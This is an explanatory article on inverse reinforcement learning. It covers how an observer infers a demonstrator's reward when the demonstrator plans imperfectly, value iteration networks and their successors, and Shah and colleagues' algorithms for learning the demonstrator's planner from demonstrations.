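# Learning a demonstrator's planner with differentiable planners, and how much demonstration data it takes

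## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person or simulated agent wants by searching for the goals that best explain their actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application so far is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

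"Demonstrator" is a safer word for the person being observed than the literature's usual "expert", because inferring what people want gets difficult when they are not very expert. People procrastinate, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so an observer who treats every action as evidence of what they want will infer wants they do not have. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems which adapt to their users increasingly treat behaviour as ground truth for preferences. To avoid this mistake, an observer needs a model of how the person gets from wants to actions, including the errors they make. Researchers disagree about where that model should come from. One proposal is to have a neural network learn it from the demonstrations.

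### Environments, rewards and plans

The standard mathematical description of someone acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $r(s,a)$, a number for how much the person wants to take action $a$ in state $s$;
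- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. In inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown, so it helps to separate it from the rest of the decision process. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) write $w$ for the environment (the states, actions and transition probabilities) and $r$ for the reward.

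A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the total discounted reward a person can expect from state $s$ onwards by following it. For planning, a slightly different quantity is more useful: $Q(s,a)$, the total to expect from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

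$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the person's best next action, averaged over the possible next states.

$Q$ appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration finds it by repeated substitution. It starts with any guess, such as zero everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Rawat and Rust explain that this works because each sweep multiplies the distance to the true solution by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the same answer from any starting point, though slowly if $\gamma$ is close to 1. The optimal policy then takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

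Suppose a woman stands at a junction at lunchtime. A café worth 8 to her is on the left. An empty block of street, worth nothing in itself, is on the right and leads to a restaurant worth 10. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let lunch end the episode. After the first sweep, turning left has a value of 8 and turning right has a value of 0, because the street is worth nothing and the estimate for what lies beyond it is still 0. The same sweep gives a value of 10 to walking from the street into the restaurant. The second sweep uses that 10 to update the value of turning right at the junction to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The third sweep changes nothing. The optimal policy is to turn right, since 9 is greater than 8.

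### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation by finding the reward function from the environment and the demonstrator's policy, or a sample of the demonstrator's actions. The obvious alternative is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to map states to actions as the demonstrator did, without inferring the reward behind them. Cloning is simpler but brittle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, and can fail at any intersection the human driver never visited. A robot that has learned a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can apply it on any street.

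The lunch example has the same structure. The copied policy is "turn right". If roadworks add two blocks to the walk to the restaurant, turning right is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, less than the café's 8. The woman would then go left, but the copied policy would still turn right. A program that had the two rewards would rerun value iteration in the new environment and go left too. This is why Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

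Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark, where the very high tax on new cars had varied so little that past behaviour gave no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Researchers estimated car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the old tax, then computed how the same buyers would behave under other tax rates.

When the woman turns right, an observer can conclude only that 0.9 times the restaurant's worth exceeds the café's. The restaurant could be worth 10 and the café either 8 or 1, and where she should eat once the roadworks start depends on which it is. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in one environment determine only part of the reward, and that the result transfers only to environments where that same part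 is what matters. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, but this result assumes that the observer already knows how the demonstrator plans.

### The planner

So far the woman has planned perfectly. Suppose instead that she looks only one step ahead, which amounts to stopping value iteration after the first sweep. She compares 8 with 0 and turns left. The environment is the same and so is the reward, yet the policy is different, because her planner is different. A planner is the whole procedure, biases included, that turns an environment and a reward function into a policy. With $D$ for the planner, the observed policy is

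$$\pi = D(w, r)$$

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also model the human as a planner and a reward. The observer's task is to find a good way to decompose the human's policy into the two.

The observer sees $\pi$ and, in the simplest case, knows $w$. To infer $r$, the observer must invert $D$, which requires some idea of what $D$ is. An observer who assumes the short-sighted woman plans perfectly will conclude from her left turn that she values the café more than 0.9 times as much as the restaurant. An assistant acting on that conclusion would book her a table at the café, although she would have enjoyed the restaurant more. An observer who uses the correct planner would infer from the same turn only that she prefers the café to an empty street, and would learn nothing about how much she values the restaurant.

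Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The natural explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to believe that their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. We wouldn't conclude that the student likes losing sleep to meet deadlines and then missing them. But an observer who does not know about the planning fallacy could not tell from the missed deadline whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

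The effect is large in real students. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. The average prediction was 33.9 days, but the average time taken was 55.5 days, not counting four students who had still not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records. Only 29.7% submitted within the time they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and more than half of the students finished later than their own worst-case prediction.

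Now take a student who hands in a thesis on day 55, and read that date through three planners. If the student's plans tend to overrun by 21 days, the student was aiming for day 34. If the plans are right on average, day 55 was the aim. If they tend to finish 21 days early, the aim was day 76. Nothing in the submission date favours one of these over the others. Buehler and colleagues could tell which way the error ran because they had asked the students beforehand; a larger pile of submission dates would not have revealed it. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove something much more general, that without assumptions about the planner any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.)

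Assuming the wrong bias can also lead an observer to misread what the student wants. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, a disproportionate preference for near-term rewards, could conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. A machine with the same belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

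### Noisy rationality

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is either an optimal planner or a noisily rational one. A noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, planner may take any action but takes better ones with exponentially higher probability.

$$P(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. As $\beta$ increases from zero to infinity, the model goes from completely random choice to deterministic optimal choice (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

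At the junction, turning right is worth 9 and turning left 8. With two actions the formula depends only on the gap between them, here 1:

| $\beta$ | Chance of turning right | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

Under this model, people rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of value. If the restaurant were worth 20, the gap would be 10, and at $\beta = 1$ the woman would take the wrong turn about once in 22,000 lunches.

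This makes errors useful to the observer. Over 100 lunches with $\beta = 1$, she should turn right about 73 times and left about 27. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is nearly 1, which is the gap in value, so the observer can infer how strongly she prefers the restaurant from how often she makes the mistake. But the formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and $Q$, so a gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.5$ would give the same probabilities.

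Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formula without treating the noise as error. These economists assume that a person chooses optimally, but that the person's wants shift from moment to moment for reasons the observer cannot see. The formula is also used well beyond route-finding. To train language models on human feedback, developers usually show people two answers and record which they prefer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe the two-option version of the formula as the standard model of these preferences, typically with one fixed $\beta$ for every person and comparison.

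The noisily rational model goes wrong when errors are systematic. Independent random errors in both directions average out with more data, but a bias that recurs in a predictable direction makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. The short-sighted woman turns left on all 100 lunches. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational will conclude that she prefers the café, and will infer a stronger preference the more lunches they see.

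Noisy rationality can mispredict people even when the observer knows their true rewards. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who could walk to work by any of three routes and takes route A four days running, although route B is best. Noisy rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others. Adjusting $\beta$ helps in some cases, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a tuned $\beta$ cannot always capture systematically biased behaviour. In the junction example, if the observer knows that the lunches are worth 8 and 10 and has to explain 100 left turns, the best available setting is $\beta = 0$, which gives left and right equal probability even though the woman turned left every time.

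An assumed planner is misspecified if it differs from the real one, and every planner anyone has written down is misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate studied how much misspecification the common models tolerate, and found that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, 2024). Years earlier, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had urged people working on goal inference for the control of AI to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes.

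### Where the planner model comes from

An observer trying to infer what people want from imperfect behaviour can model their planning in four broad ways. The first is to learn the planner from demonstrations. Shah and colleagues tried this with a differentiable planner, a neural network that computes a plan and whose weights gradient descent can adjust until its plans match the demonstrator's. The second is to describe a bias that psychologists and economists have already measured with a parametric model, an explicit formula with a few adjustable numbers such as a discount rate. The third and easiest is to keep noisy rationality and treat the person's mistakes as noise. The fourth is to fix most of the planner by hand and learn only the part in doubt, such as what the person believes about how the environment works. Shah and colleagues set out to test the first approach and ended by calling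 for a "middle ground" between flexible learning and known human biases. The choice is largely between assuming more about how people plan and collecting more demonstrations.

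## How a value iteration network plans

A value iteration network, or VIN, is a neural network with value iteration built into its layers. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Value Iteration Networks* that one sweep of the algorithm consists of convolution and max-pooling, two operations that image-recognition networks already perform. Convolution slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across an image, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several numbers. In a VIN the image is a map, and each pixel is a cell where someone could stand. Gradients can pass through both operations, so demonstrations can train the planning computation much as labelled photographs train an image classifier.

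### From map to action

The network takes in a picture of the environment and the agent's position, and puts out a probability for each action:

1. A small convolutional network turns the picture into a reward map $R$, with one number per cell.
2. A convolution layer combines the reward map with the current value map $V$, which starts at zero everywhere. The result is a separate map of Q-values for each action, called a channel.
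3. A max-pooling layer takes the largest Q-value in each cell. These maxima form the new value map.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat $K$ times with the same filters.
5. The network picks out the Q-values in the agent's own cell, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$Q_k(a,s) = \sum_{\delta} \left[ W^R_a(\delta)\,R(s+\delta) + W^V_a(\delta)\,V_{k-1}(s+\delta) \right]$$

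$$V_k(s) = \max_a Q_k(a,s)$$

Here $\delta$ runs over the 3×3 block of cells centred on $s$. Each action $a$ has its own reward filter $W^R_a$ and value filter $W^V_a$.

The Bellman equation multiplies the value of each possible next state by $\gamma T(s'|s,a)$, while the VIN multiplies the value of each neighbouring cell by $W^V_a(\delta)$. For the two to agree, the weight must be the discounted probability that action $a$ moves the agent by $\delta$. If a step north-west always succeeds and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the filter for that step has 0.9 in its top left corner and zeros in the other eight positions. Tamar and colleagues started training from filters like this in one experiment. Training does not constrain the weights to remain discounted probabilities.

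A VIN also uses the same filter in every cell, so the filter treats a step north as leading north even where there is a wall. The reward map has to make up for this. After training, it was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. That is good enough for finding a route, but the reward map of a trained VIN is not a list of what the demonstrator wants, because an obstacle can get a negative reward just for blocking the way, even if the demonstrator doesn't dislike it.

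The final layer is a softmax, the same exponential formula as noisy rationality. The VIN is a noisily rational planner if the filters match the real environment, the iterations run to convergence, and the final layer multiplies each Q-value by $\beta$. Other settings of the weights give other planners, including some that make systematic errors.

### A corridor of five cells

For example, suppose an agent can step left or right along a row of five cells. Cell 5 has a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and the discount is 0.9. In one dimension, the 3×3 filter becomes three weights, for the left cell, the agent's own cell and the right cell. The value filter for "right" is (0, 0, 0.9) and the one for "left" is (0.9, 0, 0). The reward filters pass on each cell's own reward unchanged.

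| Iteration | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Cell 5 stays at 1 because the walk ends there. (A plain VIN has no rule for endings and would add value for stepping out of cell 5 and back in. Some later planners build the ending in.)

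The first iteration puts the reward into its own cell. Each later iteration spreads it one cell further, because a 3×3 filter reaches only adjacent cells. Tamar and colleagues state that, in general, a goal $L$ steps away needs at least $L$ iterations, and that with fewer, the action the network predicts does not depend on the goal. They therefore set the number of iterations, $K$, by the size of the map: 10 for 8×8 grids, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28.

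Suppose we add a smaller reward of 0.7 in cell 1, let the walk end there too, and start the agent in cell 2. Going left is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Going right is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the full plan goes right. But the Q-value of "right" in cell 2 stays at zero until the fourth iteration, so a network that stops after three will go left. This network is short-sighted like the woman in the lunch example, except that it looks three steps ahead.

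Heavy discounting can produce the same behaviour as truncated planning. A planner that runs all its iterations with a discount of 0.5 also goes left in cell 2, where left is worth 0.35 and right is worth 0.125, and goes right in cells 3 and 4. If the near reward is cut to 0.2, the truncated planner still goes left in cell 2, but the heavily discounting one goes right, because left is now worth only 0.1 and right is still worth 0.125.

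With $K$ unchanged, a planner becomes overconfident if the floor turns icy but its filters stay the same. Each step now succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The correct filter for "right" becomes (0, 0.45, 0.45), with half of the discount on the agent's own cell and half on the next. With the correct filters and enough iterations, heading left from cell 2 has a value of 0.57 and heading right has a value of 0.55, so the best plan is to go left for the smaller reward. A planner that keeps the dry-floor filters still calculates 0.63 and 0.73, so it goes right and gets 0.55 on average instead of the predicted 0.73. The bias comes entirely from a few filter weights. On a dry floor, a planner with the icy-floor filters would be underconfident and go left for the smaller reward.

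### Fitting the planner or fitting the reward

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's action probabilities match the demonstrator's actions. Backpropagation then computes how the loss would change with each number in the network. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, write one VIN iteration as

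$$v_{k+1} = f(v_k, r, \theta)$$

where $v$ is the value map, $r$ the reward map and $\theta$ the network's weights. Gradients can flow to either $r$ or $\theta$.

In the corridor with a dry floor, let $w$ be the filter weight (so far 0.9) and $R$ the reward in cell 5 (so far 1). With at least four iterations, the value of going right from cell 2 is $w^3R$. Its derivative is $3w^2R = 2.43$ with respect to $w$ and $w^3 = 0.729$ with respect to $R$. Suppose the demonstrator goes right from cell 2 more often than the network predicts. If the observer knows the reward, holds $R$ fixed and adjusts $w$, training fits the planner, and the result implies that the demonstrator is more patient, or more confident, than the original $w$ implied. If the observer trusts the planner, holds $w$ fixed and adjusts $R$, training fits the reward, and the result implies that the demonstrator wants the reward in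 cell 5 more than the original $R$ implied. If training can adjust both, a change in either one can account for the difference between the demonstrator's behavior and the network's prediction.

With only three iterations, both derivatives are zero, because the reward needs a fourth iteration to affect the choice in cell 2. Likewise, if a demonstrator looks only three steps ahead, their action in cell 2 gives no information about that reward.

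Tamar and colleagues trained the reward map and the filters together because they only wanted the network to produce good actions. Inferring a demonstrator's reward with a VIN requires training the two separately, at least in part.

Backpropagation through $K$ iterations needs enough memory for every intermediate value map. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger relative of the VIN, which replaces the maximum with a learned gating unit, ran out of memory on 49×49 mazes on an 11-gigabyte graphics card. Their remedy was to run the iterations until the values settle at some $v^*$ and then differentiate the equation $v^* = f(v^*, r, \theta)$ itself:

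$$\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial x} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial v^*}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is either $r$ or $\theta$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In cell 4 of the icy corridor, the settled value satisfies $V = 0.45R + 0.45V$, so its derivative with respect to $R$ is 0.45/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.82, regardless of how many iterations it took to settle. The gated network solved nearly all the 49×49 mazes with this method. The method did not improve the plain VIN, and on a robot-arm task the plain VIN's average success fell from 90% to 81%.

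The method also depends on the values having converged, so it is a poor fit for a demonstrator whose bias is to stop planning early.

### Does built-in planning help on new maps?

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs to imitate shortest paths on grids with randomly placed obstacles, starts and goals, then tested them on maps that were not in the training set. A run succeeded if the network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. They compared the VINs with two reactive networks, which map the picture to an action without internal planning steps. One was a conventional convolutional network with five convolution layers. The other was a fully convolutional network whose first filter spanned the whole map, so that information about the goal could reach every cell at once.

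| Grid | VIN | Convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The reactive networks predicted single moves about as well as the VIN. On the 28×28 grids, the fully convolutional network got 9% of moves wrong and the VIN 11%, yet the VIN reached the goal far more often. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route, while the reactive networks learn the easy moves and fail at the places that determine whether the trip succeeds. Ranking these networks by how many of the demonstrator's moves they predict could therefore put them in the wrong order.

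Depth alone does not explain the VIN's advantage, because success on 16×16 grids fell from 99.3% to 95.6% when each of the $K$ iterations had its own weights. The drop was larger with less training data. The VIN could also learn from raw images. Given overhead photographs of Mars without labels for slopes too steep to cross, it succeeded on 84.8% of routes, compared with 90.3% for a planner using a separate obstacle detector trained on the true slopes.

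Reactive policies still often fail in mazes. The robot-navigation policy in *Beyond Specialization* (2026) succeeded in 70.3% of mazes without a planner and in 98.8% when A*, a classical search algorithm, supplied the direction of the next subgoal.

A network can also learn to plan without value iteration built into its design. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent network that learned to plan in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. The network's algorithm also works on grids with two to three times the area of those it trained on. Training took two billion moves of trial and error on 900,000 levels. An observer who wants to learn a person's planner will rarely have that much behaviour to learn from, which is the practical argument for building planning into the network.

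The demonstrators in the VIN tests were all shortest-path algorithms, so the results show that a VIN can learn to plan well, but not whether it can learn a particular person's flawed way of planning.

### Larger mazes

Mazes are harder than grids with random obstacles, where most routes are fairly direct. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques reproduced the near-perfect original results, then trained a VIN on 15×15 mazes, where it succeeded 75.6% of the time. In 24.6% of cells, it scored at least one move into a wall higher than at least one open move.

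The trouble comes from using negative rewards to represent walls. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues point out in *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) that a penalty learned on small maps has to outweigh only short detours. On a larger map, the detour may be so long that going through the wall scores higher. Their network gives every cell a propagation number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 0, the less value passes through the cell. An obstacle can therefore block value without having a negative reward. In a stricter version, MVProp, only positive rewards spread, and blocking is the only way to represent a wall. Ishida and Henriques's planner, CALVIN, learns the probability that each move is available in each cell and multiplies the value of the cell it leads to by that probability. CALVIN succeeded in 99.0% of the 15×15 mazes and cut the 24.6% figure to 1.6%.

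Both designs can represent obstacles outside the reward map, so what remains in the map is a better candidate for what the demonstrator wants. For inferring rewards, this may matter more than the success rates do. However, MVProp's design leaves it unable to represent a place that someone could cross but would rather avoid.

Long routes need many iterations, but a plain VIN becomes untrainable when it is very deep. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Highway Value Iteration Networks* that a 150-layer VIN failed almost completely in 25×25 mazes, even on short routes. The maximum in each layer passes gradients only through the highest-valued action, so most of the network gets little training signal. Their Highway VIN adds connections that skip layers. During training, it also tries random actions inside the planning layers, and a gate discards any result worse than ordinary value iteration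 would give. They successfully trained it with 300 layers.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) went further with a planner called DT-VIN in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*. DT-VIN computes a separate filter for each cell from the patch of maze around it, so a wall can change what a move does. It also applies the training loss at intermediate layers, but only those deep enough for the route in question. A softmax keeps the filter weights positive and their sum fixed. Without it, the gradients exploded and training failed.

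| Planner | Hardest mazes | Success | Plain VIN on the same mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVProp | 64×64, after training on smaller maps | 100% | 4% |
| CALVIN | 3D mazes, planned on an 80×80 grid with 8 headings | 69% | 41% |
| Highway VIN | 25×25, routes of 130–230 steps | 90% | 8% |
| DT-VIN | 100×100, routes of 1,200–1,800 steps | 89% | 0% |

The rows are not comparable, partly because Nardelli and colleagues trained all their networks by trial and error, which lowers a VIN's success rate. The original VIN succeeded on 82.5% of 16×16 maps when trained that way, compared with 99.3% when trained to imitate shortest paths.

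These planners were designed to get robots to their goals, so some of the improvements would make it harder to model a biased demonstrator. CALVIN trains its filters to match the movements it observes, so on an icy floor it would learn the correct filter, whatever the demonstrator believed about the ice. DT-VIN's weights sum to one, so they can't represent a discount, and a demonstrator's impatience would have to be represented in the reward map or the final layer. Its training method also needs the length of the shortest route, which it takes from the demonstration, so the length will be wrong if the demonstrator wanders.

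More recent work often drops explicit value iteration. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) uses a general recurrent network for 39×39 mazes. The network processes the maze for 50 internal iterations, with no reward map or Bellman equation, and outputs a route of 100 moves. A network like this might imitate a demonstrator well, but it has no obvious part that an observer could inspect to find out what the demonstrator wants.

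### Beyond the grid

A VIN needs only one filter per action because the same move has the same effect everywhere on a grid. Few human decisions take place on a grid, though. On a street map, one junction may have three exits and the next five. *Generalized Value Iteration Networks* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid filter with one that works on irregular graphs. This did better on planning problems, including real street networks, than converting the map to a square image.

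Tamar and colleagues also tried a VIN on web navigation, where the states are pages and the actions are links. It planned over a graph containing less than 3% of the site. Starting from the home page, it succeeded in 1,030 of 2,000 searches, compared with 1,025 for a reactive policy. Starting from random pages, where the agent often has to go back up the site's hierarchy before going down, it succeeded in 346 of 4,000, compared with 304 for the reactive policy. Both policies therefore failed on more than 90% of the searches from random pages.

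A problem without an obvious grid can sometimes be turned into one. Zhao and colleagues planned the movements of a two-jointed robot arm by treating the two joint angles as map coordinates, in steps of 20 degrees, which gives an 18×18 grid. This method becomes impractical with more joints, since a six-jointed arm would need 18⁶ cells, or about 34 million.

Newer planners replace the grid with a structure that fits the problem. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026) plans over a graph of procedural steps taken from instructional videos, and uses a smooth version of the maximum so that gradients also reach options that did not score highest. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır et al., 2025) handles very large problems in which the agent cannot see the true state. It represents the value function as a set of neural networks, whereas older methods store vectors with one number per state.

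All this assumes that someone can specify the states. Otherwise, the network has to learn a representation of the situation and predict how each action will change it. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weakness in planners that do this and then run value iteration on predicted rewards and values. If those predictions are poor, as they are early in training, the plan will be poor too, even if the planner carries out the algorithm faithfully. The paper's own planner passes long vectors between states instead of single numbers, which made it learn faster from little data. But its planning steps contain no reward number that an observer could fit or read off. It also looks only a few steps ahead, because it expands every action from every predicted state, and its performance stopped improving by four steps.

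Prediction errors also build up along the route. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to training models to predict one step at a time. On one navigation task with distant goals, a model trained on jumps of varying length raised success from 36% to 68%, with the best of three planning methods chosen for each setting. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only how far ahead a planner looked through a learned model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 9% to 86% worse than at the planner's usual 6.

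This complicates measuring a person's foresight. In the corridor, the number of iterations that best matches someone's behaviour measures how far ahead they look. But with a learned model, a short horizon may fit best only because the model's predictions are bad beyond it, and the person may have been looking much further ahead.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2025) plan a car's route by gradient descent through a driving simulator. The simulator's physics are hard-coded rather than learned, which keeps the predictions accurate. Using this kind of planner to model a human driver would mean assuming that the driver knows the physics exactly. If the driver misjudges how well the car grips the road, that mistake would distort another part of the model, most likely the inferred reward.

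## The case for learning the planner from demonstrations

By 2019 researchers had written inverse reinforcement learning algorithms for people who are short-sighted, discount the future hyperbolically, avoid risk or misunderstand how their environment works. Shah and colleagues argue that adding to this list will not solve the problem, because people are too complicated for anyone to know which bias a person is showing, and an observer who has to pick one will eventually pick the wrong one. The machine that would delete a student's draft makes this mistake by assuming a bias that some people have but that student does not. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, add that people show all the biases on the list at once, along with many others that no algorithm yet covers.

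An observer can't avoid this problem by treating people as optimal. As Rohin Shah explained to Lucas Perry in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a machine that assumes a person acts optimally will infer a reward for which the person's behaviour is already the best possible. Maximising that reward will only reproduce the behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine has to identify which parts were mistakes.

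Learning from data could also reveal biases that nobody has named. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to model artificial agents moving through mazes. The network sorted one type of agent into two groups that the researchers had not known about, even though they had trained the agents themselves. When they compared the groups, they found that one explored by following the wall on its right and the other by following the wall on its left. This example shows that the idea can work, though no comparable discovery about people appears in this line of work.

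Shah and colleagues argue for learning the planner because we don't know all the demonstrator's biases in advance. They concede that if we did, using that knowledge would certainly be better.

### Fitting the network to behaviour

Their model of the demonstrator is a VIN, written $f_\theta$, which takes in an environment $w$ and a reward $r$ and puts out a policy. They use a cross-entropy loss to measure the mismatch between that policy and the one the demonstrator actually follows, $\pi_D$:

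$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(w,r),\pi_D) = -\sum_s \sum_a \pi_D(a|s)\,\log f_\theta(w,r)(a|s)$$

In each state, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes that action and summed over the actions. Suppose the demonstrator turns right at a junction 80% of the time. The loss there is 0.69 if the network predicts 50%, 0.50 if it predicts 80%, and 0.93 if it predicts 99%. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the observed frequency. If the observer has only a record of actions and not the full policy, the loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded action.

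Given many environments $w_i$ with rewards $r_i$ and observed policies $\pi_i$, the total loss is $\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(w_i,r_i),\pi_i)$. Shah and colleagues define three operations that reduce it by gradient descent:

- Train-Planner adjusts the weights $\theta$ and holds the rewards fixed.
- Train-Reward adjusts the rewards $r_i$ and holds the weights fixed.
- Train-Jointly adjusts both.

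Train-Reward resembles a technique for finding out what an image classifier responds to, in which researchers freeze the network and adjust the image.

### What the observer has to assume

Train-Jointly on its own will find a planner and rewards that together reproduce the behaviour, but the rewards may be meaningless. Someone who perfectly pursues $r$ acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite, $-r$, and always does the worst thing for getting it. Shah and colleagues therefore add assumptions:

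- Assumption 1: the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
- Assumption 2a: the demonstrator is close to optimal.
- Assumption 2b: the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the environments.

Both of their algorithms need Assumption 1. Algorithm 1 adds 2b and Algorithm 2 adds 2a.

Assumption 1 is hard to define precisely. In a 2020 interview about the paper for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked Shah what "the same way" means. Shah said he could not write down a formal definition, since a planner that follows one rule on a particular street and a different rule everywhere else is still technically a single planner. He had in mind a reasonably simple planner that covers every environment. The code implemented this as a single neural network for all environments, because neural networks tend to favour simple functions.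 It also had a small penalty on large weights.

Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, since people may have different rules of thumb, and so different biases, for different kinds of task. There is some evidence that a person's choices are related across domains. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) used a model to predict people's choices in one domain from their choices in others, covering risk, time, losses, valuation and social matters. The model did better than guessing the median, but this advantage disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the choices it was given between people. So something about a person carries over from one kind of decision to another, though it could be their wants, their way of planning or both.

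People also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality treats their policy as fixed. If a newcomer finds a better route to work every week, a single planner fitted to the first month would describe neither the first week nor the last.

### Algorithm 1: learn the planner where the rewards are known

Algorithm 1 first runs Train-Planner on the environments where the observer knows the rewards. It then freezes the weights and runs Train-Reward on the rest.

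Suppose the planner for the woman at the junction has a single adjustable weight $g$, and a lunch's value is multiplied by $g$ for each extra block of walking. The correct value of $g$ is 0.9, but she plans as though it were 0.7, and is otherwise noisily rational with $\beta = 1$. The observer knows that the café next to her is worth 8 and the restaurant one block further on is worth 10, and sees her choose the restaurant on 27% of lunches. The logarithm of 27/73 is about −1, so $10g - 8 = -1$, and Train-Planner learns $g = 0.7$.

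Now she goes to a part of town with a sandwich shop next to her and a noodle bar one block further on. She picks each half the time. If the sandwich shop is worth 7, the noodle bar must be worth 7/0.7 = 10. An observer who had assumed the correct factor of 0.9 would have estimated 7.8. An assistant deciding whether to have noodles delivered to her desk, for an extra charge worth 2 to her, would pay if it used the learned planner but not if it used the assumed one.

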